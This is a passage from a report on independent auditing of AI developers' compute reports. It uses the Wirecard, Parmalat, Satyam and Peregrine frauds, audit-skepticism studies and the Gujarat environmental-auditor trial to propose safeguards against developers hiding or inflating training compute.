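The parliamentary inquiry published its final report on 22 June 2021 (Bundestag, 2021). It blamed both EY and Germany's finance minister for failures of oversight (Insurance Journal, *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse*, 2021). The inquiry's criticism of EY is not a finding of liability.

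The criminal trial of Markus Braun, the former chief executive, and two other managers has run since December 2022. Prosecutors allege that they invented revenues for years to deceive lenders, and put the damage at €3 billion. Oliver Bellenhaus, a defendant who used to head the Dubai operation, has confirmed the main allegations and called the figures "synthetic fictions". Braun says that the business was real and that others diverted the proceeds without his knowledge. dpa-AFX reported in November 2026 that no document had emerged to prove his involvement beyond doubt, although chat records from his phone are missing.

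In September, Braun's lawyers asked the court to suspend the trial until another court had decided a case against a former sales manager for Asia (dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026)). The trial continued, and on 1 December the presiding judge said a verdict before Christmas was unlikely (dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026)). The judges have repeatedly said they do not believe Braun, and in December 2025 a higher court found strong grounds for suspicion against him (Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*), but neither the judges' statements nor the higher court's finding is a conviction.

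According to Kurier, shareholders lost about €24 billion. Thousands of investors have sued EY. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court ruled that a model case, meant to settle questions common to all the suits, could not include claims against EY. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether EY owed the investors anything.

### EY's defence

EY said in June 2020 that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries and institutions, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover such collusion. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in response to the criticism over OCBC.

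KPMG's experience gives the collusion argument some support. The firm was hired to investigate the allegations and sent staff to the Philippines, where a bank employee told them the money was there. EY's own inquiries also eventually exposed the false documents. But KPMG refused to rely on the employee's statement, and the collusion argument is weaker for the earlier years, when EY accepted the trustee's word about money at another institution.

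Bank secrecy explains why EY might not have received an answer from OCBC, but it does not make the trustee's letter good evidence. Banks can usually disclose an account if the customer consents, so EY could have asked the trustee, who was the customer, for written permission. If he had refused, EY would have lacked sufficient evidence for a large cash balance, which is a reason to withhold a clean opinion.

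### Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. A subsidiary in the Cayman Islands claimed to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America, and its auditor, the Italian member firm of Grant Thornton, had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. Bank of America said the letter was a forgery. Parmalat staff had made it with a scanned copy of the bank's logo. According to press accounts, the auditors had let Parmalat mail their confirmation request, which would have allowed the company to intercept it and write its own reply.

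In January 2009 Ramalinga Raju, the chairman of Satyam, a large Indian software company, confessed that ₹50.4 billion (about $1 billion) of the company's reported ₹53.6 billion in cash and bank balances did not exist. In 2011 the SEC sanctioned five Indian affiliates of PwC, the network that had audited Satyam. It found that their auditors had routinely left the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations to clients and had rarely followed up with the banks. Because this was the firms' normal practice, other clients could have exploited it too.

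Russell Wasendorf, the founder of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole about $215 million of customers' money over nearly twenty years. He forged bank statements with ordinary office software and printers. He also rented a post office box and gave it to examiners as the bank's address, so their confirmation requests came to him. He typed in a false balance and mailed the forms back.

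In 2011 the real bank sent the examiners a balance of about $7 million. Soon afterwards they received a forged fax that "corrected" it to about $218 million, and they accepted it. The same thing happened with Wirecard's trustee in 2016, when a second answer replaced an awkward first one. The fraud ended in July 2012, when the industry's regulator moved to an electronic system that connected it directly to banks, bypassing the broker.

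### Matching each failure to a safeguard

The cases involve different weak points, and most have a direct equivalent in a compute audit.

| What failed | Case | How it could happen with compute | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intermediary answered in place of the institution that held the records | Wirecard, until 2019 | A reseller confirms machine time in somebody else's data centre | Write to the company that operates the machines |
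| Someone forged the reply | Parmalat | The developer makes a usage statement with a provider's logo | Ask the provider's head office to authenticate the reply, or require a digital signature |
| The client handled requests and replies | Satyam | The developer's finance team collects letters from suppliers | The auditor sends every request and receives every reply |
| The client controlled the address | Peregrine | The developer registers a web domain that resembles the provider's | Find the address independently, or use a login that the provider issues |
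| An insider gave a false answer | Wirecard, 2020 | An account manager alters the figures for an important customer | Get a second answer from an office that searches the records itself, and compare it with other evidence |

Resellers deserve particular attention because renting machines through one is normal. Suppose the developer in the worked example tells investors that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation this takes about 181,000 node-days, but its fleet ran only 100,000 node-days. The developer says it rented the other 81,000 through a reseller abroad, and the reseller sends the auditor a letter confirming that number.

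If the developer had taken its figure from the reseller, the two would match exactly, as they did for Wirecard's escrow balances. The auditor should instead ask which data centre held the servers and write to its operator for a daily record of each one. At 10 kilowatts per server, the rented servers would have used about 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity. They would have cost about $31 million at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, so the auditor can also look for the payment. If the reseller says that its contract with the operator is confidential, the claim remains unsupported, like the cash at OCBC.

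If the developer says the servers are still available, the auditor can ask it to run a training job of the auditor's choice on all of them at once, and time the job. An auditor who doubts a cash balance can similarly ask the client to transfer part of it to another bank. An invented fleet or balance would fail these tests, but passing them doesn't show that the servers or money existed at an earlier date.

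An insider at the supplier is harder to guard against, especially when the aim is to hide machine time. In the earlier example, the second cloud provider's 8,192 node-days would push the model over the threshold, but its account manager could falsely reply that the developer is not a customer. The letter would come from the right address with a genuine signature, so authenticating it would not show that the reply was false.

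Asking a second office helps only if that office searches the billing system itself. A compliance officer who forwards the question to the same account manager will pass on the same false answer. If the provider's senior managers are involved, for instance because their company has invested in the developer, the auditor needs evidence from outside both companies. At the same assumed price, the payment would be about $3.1 million and should appear on the developer's bank statements unless an affiliate paid it.

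The Peregrine and Wirecard cases also suggest how auditors should handle conflicting replies. The auditor should keep both, call the institution on a number found independently, and ask someone who wrote neither reply which is correct. A correction that arrives quickly and matches the client's figure needs more checking than the original reply.

### Invented assets and hidden compute

All four companies invented assets or claimed to hold money that was gone. Their auditors were testing whether the assets existed, and a truthful reply from the right bank would have exposed each company. The Wirecard case is therefore closest to a developer that exaggerates its compute for investors, whereas a developer just below a legal threshold gains from leaving compute out.

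This reverses the meaning of some replies. "Wirecard is not a client" was the worst reply Wirecard could have received, but a developer with a hidden account would want the provider to reply that "the developer is not a customer." An honest provider might give that reply by mistake if it searched under the developer's name and the account belonged to an affiliate. The new trustee's bank statements likewise did not mention Wirecard. The blank-form request to the cloud provider therefore also covers accounts in other names.

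Hiding a training run also takes less continued deception than inventing a bank balance. Wirecard needed a new false balance every quarter and a new trustee when the old one left, and each audit could have exposed the fraud. If each annual audit had a hypothetical, independent 20% chance of exposing an invented balance, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 89%. A developer that hides a training run may face only one audit of the report, and so only one 20% chance of exposure. A compute auditor therefore has more reason to get the first set of confirmations right.

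These four cases cannot show how often confirmations fail, because they are famous for failing. Nobody has counted the honest replies, the frauds that a confirmation prevented, or the false replies that auditors still believe. To estimate a failure rate, a regulator would have to recheck a random sample of past confirmations with the institution by a separate route. It could start with the first compute audits, when there would be few enough confirmations to recheck them all.

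## Professional skepticism and the independence of auditors

An auditor who receives a letter from a third party still has to decide whether to believe it. Auditing standards require auditors to approach that decision skeptically, but budgets, supervisors and the need to keep clients can all make it easier for them to stop asking questions.

### What the standards require

ISA 200, the international standard on an auditor's overall objectives, defines professional skepticism as an attitude. According to the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), it includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. ISAE 3000, which would cover the audit of a compute report, requires similar skepticism.

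The IAASB has also revised its standard on fraud. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so a company that reports by calendar year will first be audited under it for its 2027 accounts. The FRC's revised British edition, *ISA (UK) 240*, has the same effective date.

The old standard told auditors to stay skeptical regardless of their past experience of management's honesty. The IAASB removed the reference to past experience because it wanted auditors to approach each audit without preconceptions. *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) notes that some respondents wanted to keep the reference because they read it as a reminder to set old beliefs aside.

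A second deletion caused more argument. It removed a sentence from the old fraud standard that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms feared that the change would make them responsible for authenticating every document. Audit regulators wanted the IAASB to remove the same idea from ISA 200 too, but the IAASB left that to a separate project. Auditors must investigate a document if something suggests it is false, but they don't have to design tests to look for false documents.

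This leaves a gap for compute reports, because the auditor may receive a scheduler log as a text file that anyone could have edited without leaving a trace. Older guidance partly fills the gap. *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, reproduces guidance that auditors should consider whether they have enough evidence when the only support for a material amount is a single document of a kind that is easy to falsify. A scheduler log fits that description if it is the only evidence for 28,935 node-days.

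The IAASB's revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), also requires auditors to design their tests without favouring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that contradicts it. Before finishing the audit, they must check whether their original view of the fraud risks still holds. The standard states that even a well-run audit can miss fraud, but this does not excuse an auditor who settles for weak evidence.

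### Skepticism, suspicion and doubt

A skeptical auditor only has to recognize that something could be wrong, whereas a suspicious one believes that something probably is. Some respondents asked for the fraud standard to require a "suspicious mindset", but the IAASB refused because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones, in which investigators usually start from an allegation.

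Skeptical auditors can start from neutrality or from presumptive doubt. A neutral auditor assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty until the evidence supports one or the other. An auditor who starts from presumptive doubt treats a claim as possibly false until the evidence makes that unlikely. Either can give a clean opinion, but the doubting auditor needs more evidence first.

Suppose the developer's logs show 100,000 node-days over 100 days, and the cloud provider's reply matches them for each day. Both sets of figures came from the same export, but the auditor doesn't know this. A neutral auditor might see no sign of trouble and move on to the next test, while a doubting auditor would ask whether something other than accurate logs could explain the match.

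An exact match between records suggests that they share a source, because separate systems usually differ a little in how they treat outages, time zones and part-days. If the auditor initially puts the chance of a shared source at 50%, and separate records would match this closely only 5% of the time, the match raises that chance to about 95%.

The auditor then has to find out who made the export. If the developer copied it from the provider, the provider's figure still counts as one independent source. If the developer produced it and an account manager at the provider copied it into the reply, the auditor has no independent source.

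In the earlier example of confirmations, a clean reply from an independent provider lowered the chance of misstatement from 10% to 1.2%, but a reply copied from the developer's file would leave it at 10%. An auditor who saw an even chance that the reply was copied should put the figure at about 5.9%. The auditor could find out with little effort by telephoning the provider's billing department and then getting a fresh export for a few days of the auditor's choice.

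A well-trained neutral auditor might also notice that the match was too good, so the two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. The advantage of presumptive doubt is that the auditor asks about the source even when nothing looks odd. But asking such questions about everything takes more work, and the auditor may start to suspect fraud everywhere. An auditor who expected a lie might treat a chip reading of 53% utilisation as proof of one, although recomputation could explain it.

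When a developer reports compute just below a legal threshold, it makes sense for auditors to apply presumptive doubt to anything the developer both controls and benefits from, such as job labels, the utilisation figure and the list of suppliers. They can take a neutral approach to facts the developer cannot easily influence, such as the peak speed in a manufacturer's datasheet.

### What happens to auditors who find nothing

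Skeptical work takes time, and most warning signs have innocent explanations. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how supervisors judge staff who investigate a warning sign and find nothing. The participants were 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, from one international firm.

In 2019 Brazel and colleagues published a replication with 89 seniors from two large firms. Each senior read about Sam, a junior auditor checking a manufacturer's sporting goods division. The division's revenue had grown by about 7%, even though it had cut its workforce and production space by about a fifth. Sam investigated and went well over budget. Half the seniors read that Sam had found a significant misstatement. The others read that the division had moved some work overseas and that the revenue was correct.

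Sam did the same work in both versions, but his average rating was 3.26 when he found a misstatement and 1.65 when he did not. The scale ran from −5 to +5, and zero meant that he had met expectations. The 2016 study found almost the same averages, 3.18 and 1.69, under similar conditions.

The researchers also tried to remove the effect by giving some seniors a note in the budget file that explained why Sam had done the extra work, but it made no significant difference to the ratings. In the earlier study, consulting the supervisor during the work had not removed the effect either, even when the supervisor had approved the extra checks, according to a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

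Both averages were above zero, so the seniors thought Sam had done better than expected even when he found nothing, though they rated him lower than when he found something. The experiment had no version in which Sam ignored the warning sign, so it cannot show that careless staff get better ratings than careful ones. The case was also hypothetical, and managers and partners, who have more influence over careers, did not take part.

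Rewarding auditors for skepticism may not solve the problem. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three more experiments by Brazel and two co-authors. In the first, 112 practising auditors reviewed a case that contained a warning sign. Half had read that they had earlier been rewarded for skeptical work that found nothing. These auditors were less likely to act on the warning sign. Their answers to a questionnaire suggested that the reward had surprised them and that they preferred not to take the same risk again.

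In the second experiment, 36 professional auditors reacted in the same way, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to investigate after a reward. The researchers concluded that auditors learn at work to expect no thanks for such checks. In the third experiment, with 71 students, those who read that their supervisor consistently supported skeptical work found and pursued more warning signs. This is the most encouraging result, but the students had not yet spent years in an audit firm.

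Many checks in a compute audit would find nothing. Even if hidden training made up 10.2% of the machine time outside the declared run, about 25 of the 28 node-days in the earlier sample would contain no hidden training. If the developer were honest, this would be true of all 28. An audit firm that judged its staff by what they found would discourage them from doing these checks properly. It could instead have a reviewer judge each decision to investigate before learning what the investigation found.

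### How often external auditors find fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External auditors were the first to detect only 2% of these frauds. Tips exposed 43%, internal auditors 15% and management reviews 13%.

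This 2% is a share of the frauds that somebody discovered and a fraud examiner chose to report, so it does not measure the chance that an audit will detect a fraud. Most of the cases were thefts that might be far too small to be material to a company's accounts, and only 6% involved false financial statements. External auditors were the first to find somewhere between none and about a third of the financial statement frauds, with the upper limit assuming that every fraud they found first was of this kind. The published shares cannot narrow this range.

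Employees supplied 55% of the tips, which shows how much depends on people inside the company. The revised fraud standard requires auditors to understand a company's whistleblower programme. In the worked example, a hidden training run on 512 servers for two weeks would be hard to carry out without engineers knowing. The auditor should therefore interview some of them without their managers present, and check whether staff have a safe way to report a false label.

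ACFE found that the perpetrator had created false electronic documents or files in 28% of the fraud cases it studied. Because forgery is this common, auditors can ask where a log came from as a routine precaution, without accusing anybody.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who refuses to sign off on the accounts may lose the client. Many countries limit this conflict of interest. In the United States, for example, a listed company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors does the hiring, and the law bans the auditor from selling the company many other services.

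An audit firm can have a financial incentive to sign a false compute report. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. Refusing to sign would put $10 million of fees at risk. If the firm signed and was found out, it would lose $100 million in damages and business. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of signing is $5 million, so a firm that cared only about money would sign.

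The usual defence of this system is that an audit firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. This argument is strongest for a large firm with thousands of clients. A specialist firm with three AI developers as clients would lose about a third of its income if one left.

A regulator could reduce the auditor's incentive to sign by choosing the auditor each time, so that signing would no longer protect $10 million in future fees. It could also recheck enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, which would increase the expected cost of signing to $20 million.

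### The Gujarat trial

In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested reforms of this kind on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, the regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

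Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement in reporting does not depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

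The trial cannot show which reform mattered most, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Back-checks might have been enough without random assignment, or the fixed fee might have helped mainly because it paid for proper measurements. The researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 factories each to test assignment, payment and back-checks separately and in every combination. Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, but its effect is hard to isolate because the auditors had by then had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

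### From factories to data centres

A developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25 resembles a factory that reports emissions just below the limit. In both cases, the auditor's client gains from a low reading, and a regulator acts on the result. The Gujarat reforms are therefore a good starting point for compute audits, but each would be harder to apply.

| Gujarat reform | Version for compute audits | Main difficulty |
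|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The regulator draws an auditor from an approved list | The list may contain only a few firms, some of which have ties to the developer |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | A fixed fee gives auditors no reason to do extra work |
| Back-checks | A second team draws its own sample and writes to the suppliers again | The training run is over, so the team can retest records but not measure the run itself |
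| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if the second team agrees with them | Two teams that rely on the same false logs will agree |

An auditor who falsifies one compute report, like a developer that hides one training run, would risk being selected for a random check only once. Because there are so few reports, the regulator should back-check every one.

Qualified people may be less scarce for compute audits than for other work on AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that testing a model's dangerous abilities needs scarce specialists, whereas ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on logging and access controls. Much of a compute audit concerns logs and access, though it still needs a few people who can tell a research job from a disguised training run.

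Auditors may also depend on developers for things other than fees. An organisation that tests AI models needs early access to them, and a developer could withhold that access after an unfavourable opinion on its reported compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the AI Assurance Levels, reports that outside assessors usually get confidential information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Paying the assessor from a central fund would not remove this dependence. The regulator would have to guarantee access by law or exclude organisations that need favours from the developer.

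### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and contracts to have standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods, a body to oversee auditors, and a search for other ways to pay them. Some of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they know the problems first-hand but might also benefit from a larger audit market.

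The proposal requires a cooling-off period, a wait before people can move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. An auditor who hopes to join the developer soon has a reason to please it, and a former employee of the developer may audit records they helped create.

A waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms would shrink the pool of auditors. If 60 people in the world were qualified and 12 of them moved each year, a two-year wait would keep 24 of them, or 40%, out of work in their field at any time. A narrower rule could let former employees audit any developer except their old one. Those who still owned shares in their old employer could gain if a rival received a bad opinion, so they would have to sell the shares first, which can be difficult when the company is private.

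The proposal calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A compulsory levy on developers, as in the table, would do this without charging taxpayers. But a regulator that picks and pays the auditor has its own interests. A government that wants its national AI company to succeed might prefer a lenient auditor, and a government in a dispute with a developer might prefer a harsh one. Selecting auditors at random from a published list would limit both risks.

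Developers could object that a new auditor every year would have to learn their systems from the beginning, and that each change would expose trade secrets to more people. The regulator could instead draw an auditor for a single, non-renewable three-year term. The auditor would have time to learn the systems, and the hope of a contract extension would not influence its judgment.

The oversight body would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. The body would need some of the same scarce experts as the audit firms, and it could come under political or industry pressure. Inspection also doesn't guarantee good work. PCAOB inspectors found too little evidence behind 23% of the audits they examined in 2025.

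An oversight body for compute audits should use both file reviews like the PCAOB's and back-checks like Gujarat's, because they catch different problems. An inspector who reviews an auditor's file can see that the auditor never asked where an export came from. In a back-check, a second team can write to the provider's billing department and discover that the figures are wrong.

The case for priority is strongest for back-checks and central payment because they were part of a package that worked in a randomised trial. Cooling-off periods, which the trial did not test, are still sensible, but so few people are qualified that the narrower rule is the better choice at first.

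### Skeptical questions for the worked example

The auditor should put the same question to several people, because the revised fraud standard requires an investigation when their answers conflict. If an engineer remembers a second large training run and the finance director does not, the auditor cannot simply accept the more senior person's answer. For the report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, these questions would be a good start:

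| Question | Why ask it | Where to look for contradictory evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the figure of 100,000 node-days, and from which system? | The logs and the provider's reply agree exactly | A fresh export from the provider's billing system |
| Where did the 40% utilisation figure come from, and did it change? | At 50%, the model would reach the threshold | Chip readings and earlier drafts of the report |
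| Who relabelled jobs in the weeks before the report? | Relabelling 7,234 node-days of training could hide a crossing | The log of label changes, including reversed ones |
| What did the largest research jobs produce? | No customer pays for research, so no sales record can support the label | Saved models and interviews with the engineers |
| Who supplied machines but is missing from the list? | A second provider could add enough training to cross the threshold | Bank payments and replies from providers the developer did not name |
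| What has the developer told investors about this model? | It may want investors to see a higher figure | Investor presentations and loan applications |
| Does anyone on the audit team want work or model access from the developer? | A hopeful auditor may stop asking too early | Contracts, job applications and access agreements |
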